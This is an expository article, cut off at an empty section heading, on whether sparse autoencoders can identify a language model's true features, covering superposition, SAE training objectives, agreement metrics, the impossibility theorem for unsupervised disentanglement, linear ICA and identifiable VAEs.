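# Identifiability and the limits of sparse autoencoders for interpreting language models

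## Sparse autoencoders, features and what identifiability means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can inspect one at a time. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does from its internal computations as well as its outputs. The method has roots in the 1990s, when neuroscientists decomposed natural images into sums of a few basis signals and found a surprising match with cells in the primary visual cortex. Engineers were working on the same problem for signals in general. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this history up to present-day language models.

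In statistics and econometrics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. For SAEs, this raises two separate questions. The first is whether training could have returned different features, and the second is whether the language model itself uses the features that training did return.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer it computes an activation $x$, a vector of $d$ numbers, for each token. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the layers pass information through a running vector called the residual stream, to which attention blocks and feed-forward (MLP) blocks add their outputs in turn. An SAE can be trained on the residual stream or on the outputs of either type of block. He, Wang and colleagues (2026),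 in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on all three at every layer of two Qwen3 models.

Reading an activation one entry at a time mostly fails, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts. A concept here is a property that people can label, such as past tense or negative sentiment. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect individual entries to correspond to single concepts, since no operation there treats the coordinate axes differently from any other set of perpendicular directions.

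Researchers therefore look for directions in activation space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a fixed direction $\phi$. The projection $\phi^\top x$ then measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to the activation shifts the model's behaviour towards the concept. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts have such directions, from a strong version, in which the whole activation is approximately a weighted sum of them. There is much better evidence for the weak version. Linear classifiers can detect many concepts from activations, and adding single directions steers outputs, but other studies have found representations that spread over several interacting subspaces or depend on nonlinear transformations. An SAE needs something close to the strong version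 because it has to account for the entire activation, not just the linear concepts.

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly represents far more properties than that. The superposition hypothesis is that the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular. These features then interfere with each other. For example, take three unit directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, then projecting onto each of the other two gives −0.5 instead of 0. If we know that at most one direction is active, we can still identify it by the largest projection. But if all three are active at equal strength, they sum to the zero vector, and we can't recover any of them. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features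 are active at once. Interference is milder in high dimensions than in the plane because there is room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, and dictionary-learning methods can return interpretable directions when there is no superposition. Interpretable SAE features are therefore weak evidence of superposition.

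Put together, the two hypotheses give the model that nearly all the theory starts from:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

Here $f_j$ is the direction of the $j$-th true feature and $a_j \ge 0$ is its strength on the input. There are more features than dimensions ($m > d$), and most of the $a_j$ are zero on any one input. Many papers also add a small error term. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) generates artificial activations this way with $d = 768$, between 3,072 and 12,288 features, and about 60 of them active at a time. For a real language model, nobody knows $m$, the $f_j$ or the $a_j$, or whether the equation holds.

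### What an SAE computes

The standard SAE consists of an encoder and a linear decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$, called the code for $x$, has many more entries than $x$. Each entry is a latent, one unit of the SAE's hidden layer, and the set of non-zero latents is the code's support. Each latent has its own column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, called its atom, and the atoms together make up the dictionary. Apart from the bias, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a sum of atoms weighted by latents, the same form as the generating equation above.

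Training minimises a reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute latent values (the L1 norm), with $\lambda$ setting the balance:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

Counting the non-zero latents would measure sparsity more directly than the L1 penalty does, but the derivative of a count is zero almost everywhere, so it would give gradient descent no signal. An SAE could lower the L1 penalty by scaling down every latent and scaling up every atom to compensate, which would leave the reconstruction and the number of active latents unchanged. Implementations usually prevent this by fixing the atoms at unit length. Even then, the penalty pulls active latents below the values that would reconstruct best, an effect called shrinkage.

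The common variants differ mainly in $\sigma$. ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves the others unchanged. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each input and zeroes the rest, so it needs no L1 term. JumpReLU zeroes every value below a threshold learned separately for each latent. To train it, He and colleagues penalize the number of active latents and use an approximate gradient for the thresholds.

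The loss depends on the language model only through the activation $x$, and $f_j$, $a_j$ and $m$ do not appear in it. Training favours a short and accurate description of $x$, so linking atoms to true features requires a further argument that this description is also the true one.

### Three tasks that go by one name

Saying that SAEs "find features" conflates dictionary learning, sparse coding and labelling. Dictionary learning uses a large sample of activations to choose the dictionary's atoms. Sparse coding finds the code of one activation given a fixed dictionary. Labelling attaches a concept to a latent, typically by collecting the inputs that activate it most and having a person or a language model describe what they share. Papers often call latents "features", which makes these three tasks harder to distinguish because the same word then refers to both a unit in the SAE and a variable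 in the language model.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, write sparse coding as minimising $\|x - Dz\|_2$ over codes $z$ with at most $k$ non-zero entries, where $D$ is the dictionary, and note that the problem is NP-hard in general. Classical algorithms search for a good code separately for each input. An SAE instead uses one amortised encoder for all inputs. The encoder predicts each code in a single forward pass, and that code can be clearly worse than the one optimisation finds with the same dictionary.

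Having the right atoms does not determine the code either. Suppose the dictionary in a plane consists of $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (0, 1)$ and $w_3 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The activation $(2, 1)$ equals both $2w_1 + w_2$ and $w_1 + \sqrt{2}\,w_3$, so two codes reconstruct it exactly, each with two active latents. The L1 norm is 3 for the first code and about 2.41 for the second, so the training loss is lower for the second even if the first generated the activation.

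Nelson and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can occur in SAEs. They construct a dictionary for which, given any continuous sparse encoder that uses all the atoms, another encoder meets the same reconstruction tolerance but activates different latents on a set of inputs with positive probability. Two SAEs could therefore have the same dictionary but represent the same sentence with different atoms. The theorem shows only that such a dictionary exists, not that SAEs learn one in practice. Whether they do depends on how distinct the atoms that occur together are.

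Labelling can fail independently of both. A label may fit the top twenty examples but not what the latent does elsewhere, so Barez and colleagues also want interventions: removing the latent should remove the concept from the model's responses, and activating it alone should produce only that concept. A latent could also follow a true feature exactly and still have no label that fits, because a network may well use variables that people have no word for.

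### The same answer, up to harmless changes

Two trained SAEs never have exactly the same parameters, but some differences don't matter, such as the same feature being latent 17 in one and latent 4,002 in the other. A definition of identifiability therefore has to specify which differences are harmless. Solutions that differ only in these ways form an equivalence class.

Suppose the true variables are $u_1$ (past tense) and $u_2$ (negative sentiment), which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A network that learns $z_1 = 3u_2$ and $z_2 = 0.5u_1$ has recovered them up to permutation and rescaling. The order and scale have changed, but each latent still depends on only one variable, so a person who reads the latents one at a time will interpret them correctly. No method can do better without further conventions. Multiplying an atom by a constant and dividing its latent by the same constant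 doesn't change the reconstruction, so *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) treats order and scale as inherent ambiguities and aims only to recover directions. Requiring atoms to have unit length fixes the scale, but the sign remains ambiguous if latents can be negative.

Suppose the network learns $z_1 = u_1 + u_2$ and $z_2 = u_1 - u_2$, which recovers the true variables up to an invertible linear map. No information is lost, since $u_1 = (z_1 + z_2)/2$ and $u_2 = (z_1 - z_2)/2$, and a linear classifier can predict tense as well from $z$ as from the true variables. But neither latent represents tense or sentiment alone. A researcher who looked up the inputs on which $z_1$ is largest would find negative sentences in the past tense and might well invent a concept to fit them. The mixing remains even if we divide both latents by $\sqrt{2}$, which makes the map a rotation with a reflection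 and so preserves every length and angle.

A guarantee up to a linear map is therefore very useful for training classifiers on activations but of very little use for interpreting individual atoms. Disentanglement, meaning that each coordinate corresponds to one underlying factor, requires the stricter equivalence class.

### Consistent against correct

So far "recovery" has meant recovery of the truth. A weaker demand is that independent trainings agree with each other, and papers have often used one word for both. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, give them separate names. Write $g_\theta(x)$ for the representation that a network with parameters $\theta$ computes, and $\mathcal{H}$ for the class of harmless changes. A method is statistically identifiable if, for any two parameter settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$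 that minimise the expected loss, some $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ gives

$$\|g_\theta - h \circ g_{\theta'}\| \le \epsilon .$$

It is structurally identifiable if, for every such $\theta$, some $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ gives

$$\|h \circ g_\theta - u\| \le \epsilon ,$$

where $u$ stands for the variables that generated the data. The first condition compares runs with each other and the second compares each run with the truth. The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for agreement that is close but inexact.

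The first notion is the one in statistics textbooks. The second goes back to econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl (1950) asked whether only one structure within a model could have generated the observed distribution. This question presupposes that the true structure lies within the model. Independent component analysis (ICA), the recovery of independent signals from their mixtures, is an understandable source of confusion between the two notions. Few or no results for linear ICA establish the first without also establishing the second.

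Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If two runs, each after its own harmless change, lie within $\delta$ of the same truth $u$, then they lie within $2\delta$ of each other. Undoing the first run's change gives a bound of $2C\delta$ between the original representations, where $C$ limits how much the undoing can stretch distances. $C$ is 1 for reordering and sign flips. When $\delta = 0$, the two runs agree exactly, up to a change in $\mathcal{H}$.

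A result can be perfectly reproducible without describing the true relation. If $y = x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, every analyst who fits a line by least squares with enough data gets $y = x - 1/6$, even though the relation is not a line. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues use misspecified regression as their example and note that the fit still identifies the linear function nearest to the true one. Similarly, if activations are only roughly sparse sums of directions, every SAE training run could produce the same best sparse approximation to them. That approximation would tell us something about the activations, but it would not be a list of the variables the language model computes with.

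Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello call an SAE statistically identifiable if, in the limit of infinite data, independent trainings produce approximately the same dictionary and codes, up to reordering and sign. They use this kind of identifiability because nobody can evaluate the other kind without access to the true features. Comparing runs can still reveal errors, since two runs that differ by more than a harmless change, such as reordering, cannot both be right. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that SAEs that differ only in their random seed often learn noticeably different dictionaries.

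There is some evidence that agreement between seeds also indicates successful recovery. In simulations by Choi and colleagues, across several SAE designs and data settings, agreement between seeds correlated with recovery of the planted atoms at 0.90, and the corresponding correlation for codes was 0.99. But those activations were sparse sums of planted atoms, which ruled out the problem in the regression example that can arise with real activations.

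### Scoring agreement

To compare two dictionaries, we must first decide which atoms to pair. The usual method is one-to-one matching, which chooses the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing exactly. If the dictionaries differ in size, it matches each atom of the smaller one to a different atom of the larger and leaves the rest unmatched, as *On the Relation Between Autoencoders and Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) describes for a problem in cancer genomics. Dictionary cosine similarity (DCS) is the mean cosine similarity of the matched pairs.

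A case with three atoms shows what the matching does. One dictionary has atoms $p_1, p_2, p_3$ along the axes. The other has got the first and third right, but its second atom leans heavily towards the first axis. The cosine similarities are:

| | $q_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ | $q_2 = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ | $q_3 = (0, 0, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| $p_2 = (0, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
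| $p_3 = (0, 0, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The best one-to-one matching pairs atoms with the same number, so DCS is (1 + 0.6 + 1)/3, or about 0.87. Some papers match each atom to its most similar counterpart, even if that counterpart is already matched. *Group-SAE* (2024) calls this mean maximum cosine similarity and warns that the direction of comparison matters. In this example, the score is again 0.87 starting from the $p$ atoms, but 0.93 starting from the $q$ atoms, because $q_2$ now pairs with $p_1$. If $q_2$ were an exact copy of $q_1$, the score from the $q$ side would be 1 even though the $q$ atoms would lack the direction $p_2$. One-to-one matching would give 0.67. The gap may be modest on real SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that the two scores followed very similar trends for SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with the score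 that allows repeated matches slightly higher.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) applies the same idea to codes. It is the mean absolute correlation, over many inputs, between each latent and the variable or latent matched with it. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces its use in this field to work by Hyvärinen and Morioka in 2016. Papers differ in how they choose the matches. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) uses the pairing that maximises the mean correlation, whereas Choi and colleagues match the atoms first and then correlate the paired latents. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) averages the correlation between each true factor and its best-matching latent, and uses rank correlation, which allows for nonlinear monotonic relationships. MCC values from different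 papers may therefore not be comparable.

In the three-atom case, let the $p$ atoms be the true directions, with uncorrelated strengths $a_1, a_2, a_3$ of equal variance, and let the $q$ dictionary reconstruct every activation exactly, with negative latents allowed for simplicity. Solving for the code gives $z_1 = a_1 - \tfrac{4}{3}a_2$, $z_2 = \tfrac{5}{3}a_2$ and $z_3 = a_3$. The matched correlations are 0.6, 1 and 1, so MCC is also about 0.87. The error is in the second atom but appears in the first latent, so inspecting the atoms and inspecting the latents can lead to different conclusions. The first atom points exactly along $p_1$, but its latent correlates more strongly with $a_2$ (0.8 in absolute value) than with $a_1$, so anyone who labelled the latent by its strongest correlate would give it the wrong name.

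MCC measures recovery up to permutation and rescaling. The usual measure of recovery up to a linear map is $R^2$, the share of variance in the true variables that a linear regression on the latents explains. The sum-and-difference network, with $z_1 = u_1 + u_2$ and $z_2 = u_1 - u_2$, has an $R^2$ of 1 and an MCC of 0.71. That MCC looks fairly high, although neither latent represents a single true variable. MCC can also rise merely because the true variables are correlated, as a formula in *Who Guards the Guardians?* shows.

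A real language model has no planted atoms to check an SAE's dictionary against. The experimenter has a dictionary that reconstructs activations well, perhaps a second run for comparison, and a set of labels that look apt. Barez and colleagues advise presenting such a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition and acknowledging that others might reconstruct the activations equally well. Researchers who steer a model along a single atom, or explain its behaviour by naming the active latents, usually also assume that the learned atoms are features of the model. That assumption needs further justification.

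## The impossibility theorem for unsupervised disentanglement

Researchers working on images encountered the identifiability problem before SAEs were used on language models. A program can draw pictures of a chair from a few variables, called factors, such as the chair's width, the viewing angle and the style of its legs. Disentangled representation learning tries to train a network, on the pictures alone, so that each latent follows one factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee this without assumptions about both the method and the data. They then trained more than 12,000 models to test existing methods in practice.

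### What the β-VAE promised

Much of this work builds on the β-VAE, which Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) introduced in *β-VAE*. It is a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder turns an image $x$ into a probability distribution $q(z|x)$ over codes instead of a single code. The decoder reconstructs the image from a code drawn from that distribution. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

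The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises differences between the encoder's distribution and a fixed prior $p(z)$, which Higgins and colleagues took to be independent standard Gaussians. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary VAE. A larger $\beta$ limits how much information the code can carry and pushes the latents towards independence. Higgins and colleagues hypothesised that the most efficient code under this constraint would represent independent factors in separate latents.

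The pictures generated by β-VAEs looked convincing. On 3D chairs, a β-VAE with $\beta = 5$ used separate latents for viewing angle, width and leg style, whereas the ordinary VAE mixed width with the other two. On photographs of celebrities, a β-VAE with $\beta = 250$ separated head angle, emotion and hair style.

But Higgins and colleagues also warned that independent latents need not be disentangled, and that likelihood is a poor guide to disentanglement because a high $\beta$ can make reconstructions worse. Training used no labels, but they chose $\beta$ by looking at the pictures or by using a score that requires labelled factors, so choosing among trained models relied on someone's knowledge of the factors.

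### Two Gaussians and a rotation

A Gaussian prior raises an old problem from factor analysis. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) note in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that data cannot determine the rotation of Gaussian factors.

Let $u_1$ (a chair's width) and $u_2$ (its brightness) be independent standard Gaussians. Their joint density is

$$p(u_1, u_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(u_1^2 + u_2^2)/2}$$

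which depends only on the distance from the origin and so looks the same from every angle. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

$$v_1 = \frac{u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v_2 = \frac{u_2 - u_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both new variables have variance 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of $u_2$ and $u_1$, which is zero. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. The pair $(v_1, v_2)$ therefore has the same joint distribution as $(u_1, u_2)$.

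Suppose a decoder draws the chairs from $u_1$ and $u_2$. A second decoder could take $v_1$ and $v_2$, rotate them back by 45 degrees and then apply the first decoder. Any given picture is equally likely under both decoders. But $v_1$ rises as the chair gets wider and brighter, and $v_2$ rises as it gets narrower and brighter. We couldn't tell from any number of pictures which pair was the original. We find width and brightness more natural, but that preference doesn't come from the pictures.

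The β-VAE's objective can differ between the two pairs, even though its prior is the same for both. In the usual design, the encoder adds independent noise to each latent. If the noise levels differ, a rotation makes the noise correlated, which the encoder can't represent. Some axes can therefore score better than others, but this argument gives no reason to expect those to be the axes of width and brightness.

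### From Gaussians to any continuous factors

Gaussians are a special case. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are instead uniform between −1 and 1, they fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond. When $v_1$ is near its maximum, $v_2$ has to be near zero, so $v_1$ and $v_2$ are not independent. This dependence would reveal the rotation if the decoder had to be linear, but a nonlinear decoder can hide it.

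Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if nothing limits the mixing function, the independent components of a nonlinear mixture always have infinitely many solutions. Their journal article followed in 1999. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) summarises the construction: for any two variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, there is a function $g(x_1, x_2)$ that is independent of $x_1$. For continuous variables, one choice is the conditional distribution function

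$$g(x_1, x_2) = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1)$$

which ranks $x_2$ among all cases with the same $x_1$. Whatever $x_1$ is, this rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so knowing $x_1$ reveals nothing about it. By the standard of independence alone, any observed variable would then count as an independent component, even the brightness of a single pixel.

Locatello and colleagues turned this kind of non-uniqueness into a theorem about disentanglement. Let $u$ have at least two components and a density that factorises, $p(u) = \prod_i p(u_i)$. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$, from the range of $u$ to itself, with two properties:

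- $f(u)$ has the same distribution as $u$.
- $\partial f_i / \partial u_j \ne 0$ for every $i$ and $j$ at almost every point, so each new coordinate depends on all the old ones.

The proof reduces the general case to the Gaussian one. Write $F$ for the map that applies to each $u_i$ its own cumulative distribution function, and $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function applied to each coordinate. $F$ turns the factors into independent uniform variables, and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns those into independent standard Gaussians. An orthogonal matrix $A$ with no zero entries mixes them without changing their distribution. Undoing the first two steps restores the original distribution:

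$$f(u) = F^{-1}\big(\Phi(A\,\Phi^{-1}(F(u)))\big)$$

Every step except $A$ acts on one coordinate at a time, so only $A$ mixes coordinates. Infinitely many matrices are suitable, and each gives a different $f$.

Suppose two factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let $A$ be the 45-degree rotation above. The point (0.5, 0.9) becomes (0, 1.28) on the Gaussian scale, then (0.91, 0.91) after the rotation, and (0.82, 0.82) back on the original scale. Raising only the first factor, from 0.5 to 0.9, changes the result to (0.97, 0.50). Changing one factor therefore changes both new coordinates, even though the new coordinates are still independent and evenly spread over the whole population.

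Suppose some method returns a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to $u$. The data would be the same if the true factors were instead $f(u)$ and the decoder first undid $f$. The method would then return the same representation, which would be completely entangled with the true factors. A method that uses only the pictures must therefore fail in at least one of the two cases.

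The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible generating process. A method could still succeed on a particular kind of data, as Locatello and colleagues point out, because real processes may have structure that it can exploit. To succeed, it needs a bias that selects one of the many solutions and matches how the data arose. Some later methods avoid this limit by using extra information, such as labels or paired examples. The theorem covers only independent factors with a density, although Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones.

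### Twelve thousand models

Existing methods could still have had the right biases for the images researchers tested them on. Locatello and colleagues compared the β-VAE and five related methods that limit the code's capacity or penalise dependence between latents in different ways. They trained 12,600 models, running each method at six regularisation strengths with 50 random seeds on seven image data sets. All the models had ten latents and the same architecture, so differences between methods came from the training objectives. The factors behind these images were known, so the team could score disentanglement with six published measures.

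The ranges of scores for the six methods overlapped heavily. On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. Locatello and colleagues concluded that seeds and hyperparameters matter more than the method. That is true of the two combined, but regularisation strength by itself added only 22 percentage points. The seed's share is more troubling for anyone with a single trained model, because a run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

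A large spread would matter less if one could pick out the good runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues compared the disentanglement scores with reconstruction error, distance from the prior, the ordinary VAE's full training objective and an estimate of dependence between latents. They found some correlations but no pattern consistent enough to use for selecting models. They also tried reusing good settings from one data set on another. The table shows how often the chosen setting, run with a new seed, did at least as well as a randomly chosen model.

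| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same measure of disentanglement | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different measure | 62.6% | 54.9% |

The only high figure depends on having labels for the data set in question. On a new data set with a new measure, the result is little better than chance.

The penalties in the training objectives made the latents uncorrelated when codes were sampled from the encoder's distribution. But researchers normally use the mean of that distribution as the representation, and for most of the methods the dimensions of the mean became more dependent on each other as regularisation increased.

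These results show that the biases of six methods didn't reliably match the images in seven particular data sets. They don't follow from the theorem, which concerns arbitrary generating processes. Locatello and colleagues fixed the regularisation strengths in advance and acknowledge that another range might have favoured some method. They also describe the field's data sets as toy-like. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models, added photographs of a real robotic arm, and reached the same conclusion about selecting models without supervision.

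### Why a linear decoder changes the answer

Nelson and colleagues liken the disagreement between SAE training runs to the non-identifiability in disentanglement research. The two problems are similar, but the proof doesn't apply to SAEs without changes. It assumes a decoder that can undo $f$, and $f$ is nonlinear except in special cases such as Gaussian factors, whereas an SAE's decoder is linear. It also assumes that the factors have a density, but a sparse feature has none because its strength is exactly zero on most inputs.

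Sparsity alone would not make the features recoverable if the decoder could be any function. If two independent features are each zero on most inputs, their strengths are still independent and continuous on the inputs where both are active. The construction above can therefore mix the strengths on those inputs and leave all other inputs alone, without changing the joint distribution. The resulting features are active on the correct inputs, but their strengths are mixed whenever both are active.

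Linearity makes the larger difference. Linear ICA assumes $x = As$, where the entries of $s$ are independent sources and $A$ is an unknown mixing matrix. Comon proved in 1994 that the sources are recoverable up to order and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian. *Contributions to Theory and Algorithms of Independent Component Analysis and Signal Separation* (Eriksson, 2004) states that recovery is possible if and only if the columns of $A$ are linearly independent and no more than one source is Gaussian. Linear independence requires at least as many observed dimensions as sources.

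Comon's proof relies on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, as Theis (2004) notes in *Uniqueness of real and complex linear independent component analysis revisited*. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are themselves independent, then every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums must be Gaussian. So mixing non-Gaussian sources linearly always leaves some dependence, as with the square and the diamond. The proof still holds with a single Gaussian source because there is no second one to rotate it with.

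Sparse features are far from Gaussian. Suppose two independent features are each active on 10% of inputs, with continuous strengths, and we rotate them by 45 degrees. Each rotated variable is non-zero whenever at least one feature is active, which happens on 19% of inputs, and the two are always non-zero together. If they were independent, they would both be non-zero on only about 3.6% of inputs. In this setting, the data do single out the original axes.

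### More sources than dimensions

Superposition puts SAEs in the overcomplete case, with more sources than observed dimensions. Comon's condition then fails, because more than $d$ columns in a $d$-dimensional space can't be linearly independent. Eriksson and Koivunen (2004), in *Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models*, separate three goals that coincide when there are enough dimensions. Eriksson's thesis sets out the results:

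| Goal | Overcomplete case |
|---|---|
| Identify the mixing directions | Possible if every source is non-Gaussian and no two directions are parallel |
| Recover the sources with a matrix | Impossible |
| Determine the sources' distributions | Possible under further assumptions |

The first result implies that two observed dimensions are enough, in theory, to identify the number of independent non-Gaussian sources and their directions, however many sources there are. The guarantee fails if even one source is Gaussian. The theorem also counts exactly opposite directions as parallel, so it would treat them as one source that can take either sign. This matters for SAEs because Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that SAE dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms.

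One set of further assumptions about the sources' distributions fits sparse features rather well. It requires non-Gaussian sources with finite variance whose characteristic functions (the Fourier transforms of their distributions) are never zero. A feature that is inactive more than half the time satisfies the last condition, because its zeros contribute a constant term that outweighs the rest. For all but exceptional mixing matrices, the assumptions also limit the number of sources to $\binom{d+2}{3}$, which is 220 for ten dimensions and about 76 million for an activation with 768. Even then, only the distributions are determined, and the strengths on a particular input can remain ambiguous, just as one activation could have two exact codes under the same dictionary.

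The other assumptions fit language models less well. The theorem requires $x = As$ to hold exactly. A Gaussian error term acts like additional Gaussian sources, so the theorem as stated does not cover a model that has one. The theorem also requires independent sources, and features of text are unlikely to be independent. For example, a feature for legal writing and one for the word "plaintiff" will tend to occur together. The theory of sparse dictionaries does not always need full independence, but it places other conditions on the atoms and supports.

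There is also a practical obstacle, because the directions are identified from how the data departs from a Gaussian, and a sum of many independent contributions approaches a Gaussian. Eriksson ties the practical limits of overcomplete identification to the speed of this convergence. Because dozens of features are active on every token, the departures may be small and take a lot of data to detect.

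### What reconstruction cannot confirm

An SAE doesn't test its latents for independence, so it is not an ICA algorithm even where these theorems apply. Its loss combines reconstruction with sparsity, and reconstruction can't choose between mixed and unmixed codes. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$Dz = (DM^{-1})(Mz)$$

so the dictionary $DM^{-1}$ with the code $Mz$ gives exactly the same reconstruction as $D$ with $z$. Sparsity has to make the choice, because most matrices $M$ would turn a sparse code into a dense one. It makes the right choice only if the true features are sparse in a way that leaves no equally short or shorter description. That is an assumption about the language model's activations, and it does the work that non-Gaussian independence does in ICA.

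This dependence on assumptions carries over from the impossibility result to SAEs. The assumptions behind SAEs are much more specific than "some useful structure exists", and if they hold, recovery can be possible where Locatello and colleagues' theorem would rule it out. But a low loss shows only that the activations have a sparse linear description, not that the assumptions hold. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that SAE researchers study a network that is already trained. This gives them an advantage, because they can change the network's activations and observe what happens, which they couldn't do with a collection of chair pictures.

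## What labels, paired examples and changing conditions add

The impossibility theorem concerns methods that use single observations from one fixed distribution. Researchers who wanted to keep flexible decoders therefore looked for data with a little more structure. Suppose the chair pictures come from two catalogues, and we know which picture comes from which. In catalogue A, width has variance 4 and brightness has variance 1. In catalogue B, the variances are swapped. Within each catalogue, the two factors are independent Gaussians with mean zero. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the covariance of the new variables is half the difference between the two variances, which is −1.5 in A and +1.5 in B. The rotated variables are dependent in both catalogues, so we can reject them.

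With only one catalogue, we could rescale the factors to equal variance, and then every rotation would fit equally well. But the rescaling that equalises the variances in A leaves them at 1/4 and 4 in B, and only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees keep the factors uncorrelated in both. The catalogue label is enough to fix the axes here because it marks a change in conditions, even though it doesn't give the width of any chair.

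### The identifiable VAE

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved a result of this kind for nonlinear decoders. They write $u$ for the extra observation, which can be a class label, a time index or the previous data points in a series. To avoid a clash with earlier notation, $s$ now stands for the true factors. The data come from $x = f(s) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent noise, and the factors follow the prior

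$$p(s \mid u) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Q_i(s_i)}{Z_i(u)} \exp\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(s_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\Big]$$

The product means that the factors are independent given $u$, although they can be dependent in the data as a whole. Each term is an exponential-family distribution with sufficient statistics $T_{ij}$, parameters $\lambda_{ij}(u)$ that change with $u$, a fixed base function $Q_i$ and a normaliser $Z_i$. For a Gaussian factor whose mean and variance both depend on $u$, the statistics are $s_i$ and $s_i^2$, so $k = 2$.

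The theorem requires an injective $f$, meaning that different factor values never give the same noiseless observation, and it places mild conditions on the noise and the statistics. The demanding requirement concerns $u$. There must be $nk + 1$ distinct values $u_0, \dots, u_{nk}$ for which the matrix

$$L = \big(\lambda(u_1) - \lambda(u_0),\ \dots,\ \lambda(u_{nk}) - \lambda(u_0)\big)$$

is invertible. Five Gaussian factors with changing means and variances therefore need at least 11 conditions. The conditions must also affect the factors differently. If each one multiplied every variance by the same number, $L$ would not be invertible however many conditions there were.

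Under these assumptions, any two models that give the same distribution of $x$ for every $u$ have sufficient statistics that agree up to a linear map and a constant. The linear map can still mix the factors. Two further theorems rule out this mixing under smoothness conditions, when $k \ge 2$ or when $k = 1$ and the statistic is not monotonic, as with $s_i^2$ when only the variance changes. Each learned latent is then a function of one true factor, but that function need not be linear, so this result recovers less than linear ICA does.

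Changing conditions do not remove the ambiguity if the factors are Gaussian and only their means change, because we can rotate the factors and their means together and get the same data. For example, catalogues that differed only in average width and average brightness would not resolve it.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested their method, the identifiable VAE, on artificial time series with up to five factors. They divided each series into 40 segments of 1,000 samples, used the segment label as $u$, and mixed the factors with a neural network. With five factors, the identifiable VAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a related method recovered the factors poorly. The ordinary VAE had the same architecture apart from the prior, which is good evidence that the extra information was responsible for the improvement. However, the simulation was designed to satisfy the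 theorem's assumptions. Khemakhem and colleagues also claimed in the published paper that the theorem covered discrete observations, but they later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim. Their experiments suggest that recovery may be possible there too.

### Pairs that differ in a few factors

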